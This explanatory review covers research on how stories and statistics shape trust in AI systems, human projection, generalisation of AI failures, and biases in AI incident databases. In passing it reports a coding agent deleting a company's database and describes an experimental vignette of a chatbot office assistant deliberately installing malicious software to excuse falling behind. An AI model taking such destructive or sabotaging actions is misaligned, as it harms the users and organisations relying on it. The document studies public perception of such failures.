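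Even a balanced set of testimonials may influence people's choices. In an earlier study by Ubel, 58% of people who read no testimonials chose bypass, the highest rate of any group, according to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids.

Line and colleagues got a less encouraging result from pictures. They showed some participants a pictograph of 100 patients, with one circled to show that Jamie was among them. The picture made people more favourable to the treatment, but Jamie's story lowered their opinion by as much with the picture as without it. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the story reduced belief in the treatment's effectiveness by 1.49 and the picture increased it by 1.02, offsetting about two-thirds of the story's effect.

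It isn't clear why the two teams disagree. Fagerlin's participants compared two treatments after reading a mixture of stories, which may have made them pay more attention to the numbers, whereas Line's participants judged one treatment after a single story with a bad outcome. Pictures probably help people use statistics, but it would be unwise to rely on them to cancel out a story's effect.

Line's last experiment was closer to real life. All 1,408 participants read several pages of medical information about epidurals, hormonal contraceptive coils and tests for the virus that causes cervical cancer, but only some first read real patients' complaints about each. The complaints still lowered people's opinions, but by much less than Jamie's story had, and the pictures made little difference. The complaints mentioned side effects and distress, so some of the change could have been a reasonable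 response to new information.

### Why stories persuade

The traditional explanation is *vividness*. A vivid message is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture, and psychologists long expected this alone to make it more persuasive. In 1982 Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Collins and colleagues later suggested that the effect was an illusion. Their participants rated colourful messages as more persuasive, but these messages changed their attitudes no more than plain ones did.

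*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and concluded that vivid messages are more persuasive than dull ones, but that the effect is fairly small. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions by 0.39 more. Without the most extreme studies, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. In some experiments vividness backfired, possibly because the details distracted people from the argument. The effect on intentions was larger for testimonials than for other kinds of vivid material, so a personal account may be more persuasive than concrete wording alone.

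Part of the power of stories may come from memory. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the *availability heuristic*. Someone might estimate the divorce rate from the divorces among their friends. If stories are easier to recall than statistics, they should gain influence over time.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, compared the effects of stories and statistics using reviews of imaginary products. Participants guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive, and could win $30 for accuracy. For one product they saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they saw a single review with a story attached, such as a customer's account of stale sushi and a rude waiter. They guessed immediately and again a day later.

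The three economists give results for 984 people in a VoxEU column reprinted by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. At first, statistics moved people's guesses by about 20 percentage points and stories by about 18. A day later, the effect of statistics had shrunk to about 5 points and that of stories to about 12. In the published version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the effect of statistics faded by 73% and that of stories by 32%. If the study had measured only the first guesses, the two would have seemed about equally persuasive, and many of the experiments in the meta-analyses may have measured only immediate effects.

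Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to interference between memories. One set of review figures is easy to confuse with another, whereas a story about stale sushi is distinctive. The gap between stories and statistics grew when people had more products to remember. People remembered stories less well when the stories resembled one another. The effect of a statistic lasted longer when people were asked to imagine a typical review while reading the statistic.

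Stories can keep some influence even after people learn to disregard them. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies from one analyst's recommendation, sometimes with a story attached. They then told participants that some recommendations concerned a different company, which made them worthless. A bare recommendation still moved people's estimates by about 1 percentage point, and one with a story by 4.2 points. The effect is small, but a worthless recommendation should have had no effect at all. People were also more confident in their estimates after a worthless story than after a worthless bare recommendation. About a third of the effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them.

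When Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with more neutral ones, the extra effect disappeared. This suggests that a story's emotional direction matters more than its detail. The guide for decision-aid designers describes a vaccination study with a similar result, in which highly emotional stories had more effect on perceived risk but richer ones did not.

Emotion may also explain why people don't necessarily reason better when more is at stake. In *Involved but Inaccurate*, Freling, Saini and Yang asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One had better customer satisfaction ratings, while a colleague's experience favoured the other. Making people more involved in the decision led them to rely less on the colleague's story, unless it also made them feel vulnerable, in which case they relied on it more. A follow-up study traced the difference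 to emotional engagement.

The evidence that readers must identify with the teller is weaker. In Line's experiment with real patients' complaints, the stories lowered women's opinions of the treatments but barely changed men's. This fits the idea that people respond to stories about decisions they might face themselves, but the difference between the sexes could have been due to chance.

### Predictions for stories about AI

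None of these experiments involved an AI system, so their implications for AI are predictions. If Freling's findings carry over, a story about a chatbot missing a heart attack should influence people more than the chatbot's error rate, especially people with heart trouble. For a tool that formats spreadsheets, the error rate should persuade people more than a colleague's complaint.

Failure stories probably also lower trust more than success stories raise it, at least among people who have already seen good statistics. Most people have seen no statistics about the chatbot they use. For them, a testimonial like Jason Aten's, in which ChatGPT spotted his heart failure, could be about as persuasive as a large, careful evaluation.

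People's trust in an AI system could differ from their willingness to rely on it. A programmer might believe a report that coding agents almost never delete databases, then read Jeremy Crane's account of losing his database and refuse to give an agent access. That would fit the finding that statistics affect beliefs more and stories affect intentions more. The refusal may be reasonable, because even a rare failure can do too much damage to risk.

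These predictions could fail because AI users have their own experience. Line and colleagues chose B-12 injections because few people would have strong opinions about them, but someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years may be harder to sway with either a story or a statistic.

A story's influence should fade more slowly than a statistic's. A reader who sees an error rate and an account of a disaster on the same morning will probably remember more of the account the next day, and it may still have some influence on them after they learn it was a hoax. But similar stories interfere with one another in memory, so the tenth account of a coding agent deleting somebody's files should be less memorable than the first.

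## Experiments on hearing about AI failures and successes

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on AI systems, but seldom with anything as detailed as a user's own story. Dreyfuss and Raux came closest in *Human Learning about AI* (2025). They showed parents real exchanges between other users and Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, and then tracked whether the parents later used the chatbot.

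Dewey compares a user's question with a set of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest one. The website's team has checked these answers. When Dewey picks the wrong match, the advice is sound but doesn't address the user's question.

Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 conversations for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and both had received a useless answer. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. In five pairs, the answers were equally useless but one mistake was much easier to understand than the other. In one of these pairs, both users wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. One got advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back of the car, and the other got advice on brands of baby food.

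The 905 participants each read three conversations in which Dewey was helpful, followed by two in which it failed. About half saw the understandable failures and the rest saw the strange ones. After each conversation, they estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated how much they trusted it.

Both groups became less confident after the failures, but among people who had read the strange failures, estimates of Dewey's performance fell 80% further and trust fell 75% further. At the end, everyone could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had read the strange failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

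Dreyfuss and Raux also matched internet addresses to check who used Dewey in the following three weeks. The shares were 1.3% and 3.3%, or roughly 6 and 15 people. These numbers are too small to give a good estimate of the size of the effect, but studies of this kind rarely measure real use.

It's less clear that these parents were unreasonable. Nobody had explained Dewey's matching process to them, and it would be a worrying sign if a human adviser confused car seats with baby food. The same inference works badly for Dewey, which was highly accurate overall but made some mistakes that no person would make. Strange mistakes are also more entertaining to share than dull ones, so the failures that spread furthest online may well be the ones readers are most likely to overinterpret.

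### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term *human projection* for the underlying habit of assuming that whatever predicts a person's performance also predicts an AI system's. Their model of this habit has two parts.

The first is how we ordinarily judge people. We assume that a person has some level of ability, θ, and that each task has some difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty, so we take solving a hard problem as strong evidence of high ability and failing an easy one as strong evidence of low ability. This is usually fair to people, since a student who can do algebra can nearly always add.

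The second part is the projection itself. People know roughly how hard a task is for humans, but not how hard it is for an AI system, so they use the first to guess the second:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ ranges from 0 for someone who correctly judges how hard problems are for the AI to 1 for someone who assumes they are as hard for the AI as for humans. Suppose 10% of people get a problem wrong, while an AI system gets it wrong half the time. A person with a λ of 0.75 will put the problem's difficulty for the AI at 20%, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. If she sees the system fail, she will think it failed an easy problem and lower her opinion of it too much.

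Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average human participant, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and those they found hard. But 911 other participants overestimated its performance on the easiest problems, giving it about a 90% chance of solving them, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it a 65% chance.

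Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised their prediction for another. A success raised their prediction more if the problem was hard for humans. The researchers estimated by regression that solving a problem that 87% of people get wrong raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more than solving one that only 7% get wrong. For failures, the equivalent difference between easy and hard problems was about 5 points. Current models are much better at mathematics than ChatGPT 3.5 was, but the experiment measured people's expectations, which will mislead them wherever a system's weaknesses differ from a human's.

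Success stories can therefore lead people to trust AI with tasks it does badly. ChatGPT passed an exam in a business-school course but failed to count the letters "r" in "strawberry". Someone who hears only about the exam will probably be too ready to trust it with counting.

### When projection leads to too much reliance

In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI system should answer a mathematics problem, and learned each time whether the answer was correct. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each. After 60 rounds, participants decided who should answer ten more problems of each kind. The table shows the expected number of correct answers for the main options.

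| Who answers | Grade school | High school | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans for both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| Humans for grade school, AI for high school | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

For half of the participants, the researchers named the AI system Morgan, gave it a human-like logo, and displayed its sample answers as if someone were typing them. The rest read about a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best combination, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

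In an earlier and larger sample of 309 people, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were easier for humans. The researchers made this clearer for the second sample.

These people had 60 results to learn from, so human projection can evidently persist through a fair amount of experience. It can also lead people to rely on AI too much or too little, depending on what they have seen. Overtrust lost these people only 1.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, while refusing the AI altogether would have lost them 4.3. Overtrust would matter more in a job where mistakes on the "easy" part do the most harm.

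Undertrust can last longer, though. In the researchers' model, a person who projects completely can always get stuck at using no AI, because someone who never uses it gets no evidence to correct a low opinion, while someone who overuses it sees its failures. This suggests that a frightening story could have a lasting effect on someone who hasn't tried a system, even if it would soon wear off for a regular user.

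### Judging one AI system by another's failure

A reader may also apply a story to systems that weren't involved. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, which found that people do this more readily with algorithms than with humans. The title refers to this difference.

One study used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky would be to get disability benefits wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

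The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later study, participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored low. But in a study of 400 people, the gap was statistically detectable only among those who scored above 3.17, slightly below the average, on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology.

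Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as very similar to one another. They asked 502 participants to rate how similar either the algorithms or the people doing such work were to one another. Algorithms were rated 5.60 and people 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. That is weak evidence that perceived similarity caused the gap, because participants rated similarity after predicting the failures and may have been justifying their predictions.

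An experiment with 403 people gives better evidence. Some read an extra passage explaining that different contractors train the states' algorithms, which therefore have very little in common. Participants who didn't read the passage rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 5.28 and another person's at 4.39. Those who did gave ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The passage was heavy-handed, and some participants may simply have given the answer it suggested.

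Human oversight also removed the effect. When participants read that the second state's algorithm would assist an official who made the final decision, they expected slightly fewer errors than from a person working alone.

In several of the studies, including these last ones, all participants first read that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, but the gap between algorithms and people remained. So a statistic about the task didn't stop participants from generalising, but information about how the systems differed did.

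The studies described here compared people who had read about an algorithm's failure with people who had read about a person's, but had no group that read about no failure. Part of the gap could therefore come from a lower opinion of government algorithms to begin with, although that wouldn't explain why the passage about contractors removed the gap. The studies also measured judgments and intentions rather than reliance. In one, parents said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits if an algorithm calculated them, but the choice was hypothetical.

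*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) describes four more experiments in which people generalised an AI system's errors more widely than comparable human errors. These experiments also measured people's perceptions of other systems, in consumer settings. The paper proposes a different explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

The two explanations suggest different responses for a developer when a competitor's AI system has just failed disastrously. If people think all AI systems are the same, the developer should explain how its own system differs. If they think AI systems can't learn, the developer should show that it has found and fixed similar faults before. Both explanations could be true, and an experiment could test them by giving each kind of information to a separate group.

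### Moral spillover

Some AI stories are about apparent misconduct, not just error. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied *moral spillover*, in which an attitude towards one agent extends to others. In their first experiment, 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant disrupted everyone else's work by deliberately downloading malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software with little effect.

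The government studies lacked this comparison with a harmless version, which isolates the effect of the misconduct itself. People who read about the sabotage thought chatbot assistants in general were more likely to behave immorally, less likely to behave well and less deserving of moral concern. But people drew the same conclusions about human assistants when the saboteur was human, and the spillover did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

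In the second experiment, with 684 people, the results differed for AIs and humans. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants judged AIs or humans in general instead of just assistants. An AI Ezal's behaviour still affected their view of AIs, but a human Ezal's behaviour didn't affect their view of humans. Yet they judged the AI Ezal less harshly than the human one.

Manoli and colleagues offer the same explanation as Longoni's team, that AI systems seem more alike than people do. Together, the two sets of results suggest that people generalise within a narrow occupation whether a person or an AI is at fault, and that they treat "AI" as a narrow category even though it covers everything from chatbots to surgical robots. The assistant was imaginary, though, and the experiments measured only attitudes.

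Generalising from one AI system to another is sometimes reasonable. The government algorithms came from different contractors or from agencies' own staff, so a fault in one was weak evidence about the others. But many chatbots and coding agents run on the same few models. If the PocketOS deletion happened because Anthropic's model tends to guess, the story is relevant to every product that uses that model, not only Cursor's. To the extent that the cause was Railway's old command, which had no delay, the story is relevant to anyone who uses a hosting service with a similar command, whichever model they choose.

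### Reading one system's record

People don't always judge evidence about AI more severely than evidence about humans. In Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, 900 participants looked at records of eight successes and failures and decided whether to "count on" the next attempt. The records were identical for everyone, but some participants believed they came from an AI model (ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot) predicting the stock market, others from human forecasters, and others from dice.

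Seeing more successes in a record made participants more willing to count on the next attempt. This effect was strongest for human forecasters, weaker for AI and weakest for dice. Participants evidently thought past performance was less informative about future performance for an AI model than for a person. Their willingness to count on the next attempt is closer to a measure of reliance than a trust rating is, since they had to make a decision, though Herold and colleagues treat it mainly as a measure of belief.

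That seems hard to reconcile with algorithmic transference, but Longoni's participants judged one algorithm by another's failure, while Herold's judged a source by its own record. A person could believe without contradiction that AI systems are all alike and that any one of them is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The task may also have mattered, because a short record of stock-market predictions is weak evidence of skill.

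### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Experiments show that people use accuracy figures, the obvious alternative to stories, when judging AI systems. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether a speed dater would want to see a date again. They read about the couple, made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the model's answer, and also asked people how much they trusted the model.

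Some participants saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. The figures were true, because the researchers had built several models that made the same predictions on the cases in the experiment. People who saw 90% or 95% generally followed the model more often than those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure.

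After 20 predictions, everyone learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. The model had been right 80% of the time. Its stated accuracy still influenced people after that, but much less. It explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. Trust ratings changed in a similar way.

A model with a true accuracy of 95% would make four or more mistakes in 20 cases less than 2% of the time, so anyone who had seen that figure had good reason to doubt that it applied here. For a model with an accuracy of 90%, the chance is about 13%, so the feedback was only mild evidence against the figure. What people should do then depends on how closely they think the earlier cases resemble the new ones. The results therefore don't show that people simply ignore statistics once they have some experience.

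In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right in either 55% or all of the first 20 cases. People who saw it get every case right relied on it more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, but among those who saw 55% accuracy, the difference was too small to detect. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. Both stated and observed accuracy affected reliance, and stated accuracy did so even when the model had been right only 55% of the time.

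Yin and colleagues also looked at why individuals changed their minds about the model. The data suggested that people trusted it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had performed far below its stated accuracy. A company that advertises too high an accuracy may therefore lose trust even among users whom its product outperforms.

The observed accuracy in these experiments was a statistic calculated over 20 cases and displayed on a screen. Users of real chatbots rarely get such a score, and often never find out which answers were wrong. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to everyday experience by revealing outcomes one at a time.

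Their participants, 800 in one experiment and 711 in another, also predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. The researchers measured reliance by the *weight of advice*, which is how far people moved towards the model's prediction as a fraction of the gap between their first guess and that prediction. For example, someone who first guesses 40%, sees the model's prediction of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5.

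Learning the true outcome after each prediction raised the weight people gave the model's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Charts showing which facts had influenced the model had a smaller and less reliable effect. Ahn and colleagues had expected both the feedback and the charts to increase trust. The feedback improved people's predictions only modestly, so their accuracy rose less than their reliance on the model.

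People might neglect an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, using a system that was right about 75% of the time on loan applications. They gave some participants an analogy that compared the figure with something more familiar. In experiments with 281 and 248 people, the analogies slightly improved some measures of trust but didn't help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong.

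He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans. Someone who thinks she is right 85% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, however well she understands the figure. Users therefore need to know their own accuracy as well as the system's. Yin's feedback screen showed people how well they had done themselves. Testimonials almost never include information about how well the reader would have done without the AI.

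### Messages that present AI favourably

There is less evidence about what raises trust before someone uses a system. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three short videos about large language models and showed one, or none, to each of 470 people. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools for various jobs, and one presented them as potential companions.

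The companion video led people to credit language models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions or knowing things, but it did not make them trust the models more. On a seven-point scale, trust in the models' answers averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. The averages for the machine video and for no video were in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

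Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested reliance with 604 new participants, who answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an invented assistant called Theta. A language model had written Theta's answers in advance, and half of them were wrong. People agreed with Theta at similar rates whichever video they had watched, with averages between 74% and 77%.

The machine video did make people more cautious about self-contradictory answers. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of these, compared with 62% for all participants. But this caution offers limited protection. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones, presumably because the questions were too hard for them to tell the difference.

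This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, in which a human-like presentation did affect people's behavior, but the tasks were quite different. Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to decide which kinds of work to hand over, which depends on their general idea of what an AI can do. Chen's participants could judge a specific answer by its wording. A flattering description may have more influence on whether someone gives an agent a job than on whether they believe a particular sentence.

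Using the assistant also weakened the effect of the companion video, just as some contact with a system reduced the influence of its stated accuracy. People who had watched the video rated language models' cognitive abilities lower if they had already answered questions with Theta's help (5.41) than if they had not (5.83).

None of the videos was a testimonial, and none described a success as dramatic as a chatbot spotting heart failure. The closest example in these experiments was ChatGPT solving a hard mathematics problem, which raised people's expectations more than solving an easy one did. The experiments did not test whether a medical rescue has the same effect, though that is a reasonable guess.

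### A direct test of testimonials against accuracy figures

None of these studies compared people given a user's testimonial about an AI assistant with people given its accuracy figure. Their results can't be combined to make that comparison, because the studies used different systems, tasks and measures. For example, a ten-point drop in the share of parents choosing a link to Dewey can't be compared with a change in how often people followed a speed-dating model.

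A suitable experiment could take most of its design from the existing ones. The researchers would choose an assistant and a large set of questions with known answers, perhaps about drug interactions, and collect real testimonials from its users. They would randomly assign participants to read a success story, a failure story or no story, and separately assign them to see an accuracy figure of 70%, a figure of 90% or no figure. To keep both figures true, they could follow Yin's method and use two versions of the assistant that differ in overall accuracy but give the same answers to the questions in the experiment.

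This makes nine groups. Every participant would answer 40 questions, see the assistant's answer to each and have a chance to switch. They would also rate their trust, to show whether a story changes the attitude, the behaviour or both. The researchers would need to count separately how many wrong answers people accepted and how many right answers they rejected, because a story that reduces reliance on all answers would lead people to accept fewer wrong ones but reject more right ones.

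The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 39% and 49% in the Dewey study, it would need about 380 people per group, or around 3,400 for nine groups. Fewer people might be enough if the experiment measured each person's reliance over 40 questions, which would be more precise than a single yes-or-no choice.

The most useful result would be an estimate of how stories affect reliance compared with changes in measured accuracy. For example, if participants who saw the 90% figure and a failure story relied on the assistant as little as those who saw the 70% figure and no story, the story would have reduced reliance as much as a 20-percentage-point drop in measured accuracy. A developer could use that estimate to decide how prominently to display its test results after a widely shared failure, and a safety evaluator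 could use it to judge how inaccurate users' impressions were likely to be.

The design should also test whether people adjust properly for how a story was selected. Researchers could tell half of the participants who read a story that it was a randomly chosen conversation, and tell the other half that a user chose it to post online. The random conversation deserves much more weight, for the reasons given in the section on failure rates. If both had the same effect on readers' trust, telling them how a story was selected wouldn't be enough to correct it.

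Other variations could compare failure stories about understandable mistakes with stories about strange ones. Some participants could use a different assistant from the one in the story, with or without being told whether the two share a model. The researchers should also test people again a day later, since stories fade from memory more slowly than figures, and give everyone feedback halfway through the questions. If the effect of a testimonial disappeared after 20 answers with feedback, it would mainly be a problem for new users and for tasks where nobody finds out that the AI was wrong.

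## Who reports AI failures, and what collected reports can show

Researchers chose which stories people read in these experiments, but in everyday life people read the stories that others choose to tell, which can be a small and unusual part of what happened. Some of the best measurements of underreporting come from medicine. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of harmful drug reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94%.

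That leaves 6% of reactions reported, so a regulator would have to multiply the number of reports by about 17 to estimate the number of reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, the share of reactions that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%. 100 reports would represent about 560 reactions at the lower rate and 5,000 at the higher. Even in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was 85%.

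Doctors at least have a standard form and a professional reason to fill it in. A chatbot user can usually click a thumbs-down button, but only the developer sees the result. The drug studies also had a fuller count of reactions to compare with the reports, which researchers rarely have for AI failures. The probability of a report could be far below 6% for a wrong answer from a chatbot and far above 6% for an agent that deletes a company's database.

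People also report some experiences more readily than others. Online product ratings tend to form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2017) gives two reasons. People mostly buy things they already expect to like, which raises the ratings. Buyers with strong opinions are also more likely to write a review than buyers who thought the product was all right, which reduces the number of middling ratings.

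In *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) looked for the same pattern in more than 280 million reviews from 25 websites. Extreme ratings dominated on most of the sites, but the degree depended on how reviewers chose what to review. Surveys and experiments again suggested that people with extreme opinions were more eager to post, and that this made the reviews less informative.

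Stories about AI probably also underrepresent middling experiences. Suppose 10,000 people use a coding agent for a month. It delights 1,000 of them, does an acceptable job for 8,500 and destroys something important for 500. If 10% of the delighted users, 1% of the satisfied ones and 20% of the victims post about it, there will be 100 raves, 85 lukewarm posts and 100 horror stories. Raves and horror stories will each make up about 35% of the posts, although only 10% of users were delighted and only 5% had a disaster.

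### From an event to a database entry

Much of the research on AI failures uses incident databases, which add several more stages of selection. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm (detection) and realise that an AI system was involved (attribution). Somebody has to make a record that survives (recording), and the record has to reach a person who will report it (disclosure). The database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

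A dramatic harm can pass all six within days. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of its worked cases. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a slow and private harm, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people who live in certain postcodes.

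Some failures are harder for people to notice than others. The student knew at once that something had gone wrong, but a loan applicant may have half expected her refusal and can't see that a similar person in the next postcode got the loan.

**Attribution.** The police came because of an AI system's alert. The applicant may not know that a model scored her at all.

Some AI failures leave clearer records than others. An error that brings armed police leaves paperwork and witnesses. When a bank's model scores an applicant wrongly, the bank has the score on file, but nobody has marked it as a mistake, and the bank may replace the model before anyone checks.

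**Disclosure.** The student's family had strong reasons to talk to reporters. The applicant has only a refusal letter to show a reporter, and the bank has good reasons to keep quiet.

Contributors to a database of AI failures can easily find American news in English, but stories in local newspapers in other languages are harder for them to find.

Incident databases generally define an incident as an event, so a handcuffing on a particular day plainly counts, but a slight disadvantage spread over thousands of decisions may not.

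A case must pass all six filters to reach the database, so their effects multiply. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases will reach the database. If another kind has a 30% chance at each, only 0.07% will, so a threefold difference at each filter becomes a 729-fold difference overall. A database could therefore contain hundreds of wrongful arrests and no unfair credit scores, even if unfair credit scores were much more common.

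The two best-known databases collect reports in different ways. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. It had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to come across. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial service, and it had 9,218 incidents. It groups articles within a four-day window, so an event that newspapers return to a month later can appear as a new incident. Some of the difference between the two totals is therefore due to how the databases count incidents.

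### Whose failures the databases contain

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, along with 4,743 articles and other reports about them. Almost all the reports were in English. A handful of people had submitted hundreds each, and the most prolific were current or former editors of the database. One of these editors said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got, let alone how serious it was.

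Contributors' interests may affect which products look troublesome. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspected that the number was partly due to the interests of a small group of editors who had submitted many of the reports.

Large technology companies had developed or deployed the AI in 35% of the incidents, and 41 incidents were Tesla crashes. Neither figure implies that these companies' products are less safe than those of other companies, because large companies have more users and journalists can sell a story about Tesla more easily than one about a little-known warehouse software supplier.

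A much larger collection shows the same concentration. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents. This matching left out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any matched company except Alphabet. The researchers warn that databases depend on the media and so over-represent large companies and those in the English-speaking world.

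Companies described the incident in their own filings in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). They write filings for investors and leave out whatever won't affect the share price. They may also have discussed an incident elsewhere, so its absence from the filings doesn't mean that they concealed it.

But the AI Incident Database hasn't had much success getting companies' accounts either. In 2023, its editors began labeling reports in which a developer or deployer responded to an incident. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this label, and 97% of them didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians, and others contained a company's remarks to a journalist. The database usually records what outsiders saw and seldom includes what was in the company's logs.

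Collected reports also over-represent some kinds of harm and under-represent others. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, often through deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Li and colleagues suspect that the media over-report deepfakes because they are sensational and easy to understand. Cases where students and employees secretly use AI are probably under-reported, because the people who know about them want to hide them. Harms that build up over years, such as the loss of a skill, may never produce an event to report.

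Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't been using the AI system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, and Li and colleagues conclude that generative AI distributes harm differently from older systems. That may be right, but some of the difference could come from which victims realize they were harmed. A woman who discovers a fake pornographic video of herself knows that she has been wronged, while a man who follows a chatbot's bad financial advice may blame the market.

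Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, and the number from each database varied widely. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143, the AI Incident Database 47, and a third collection, AIAAIC, the rest. The researchers removed duplicates, so the last two may have contained more of these incidents than were attributed to them. In 112 cases, the reports didn't have enough detail to classify the harm to the child.

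Causes were even harder to determine. Two coders reached only moderate agreement about what had gone wrong, and the researchers treat all their findings on causes as provisional. They found that misuse, poor oversight and unsuitable settings accompanied harm more often than defects in the AI model did. However, a journalist can easily find out that a pupil misused an app, but has little chance of finding a defect in the model behind it. The cases are therefore good evidence that testing only the model will miss some harms to children, but weaker evidence about which causes are most common.

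Counts from the developers don't depend on journalists, but they have their own bias. Trout and colleagues used figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on banned accounts and harmful content. A company that spends more on detection finds more violations, so a safer product can have a worse record. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Abuse per message might have fallen slightly, or considerably if OpenAI also got better at finding it.

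Media coverage may have pushed the figures in both directions. Trout and colleagues point out that growing interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each new failure less newsworthy. They suspect that under-reporting is the stronger effect.

### A search for AI misconduct on X

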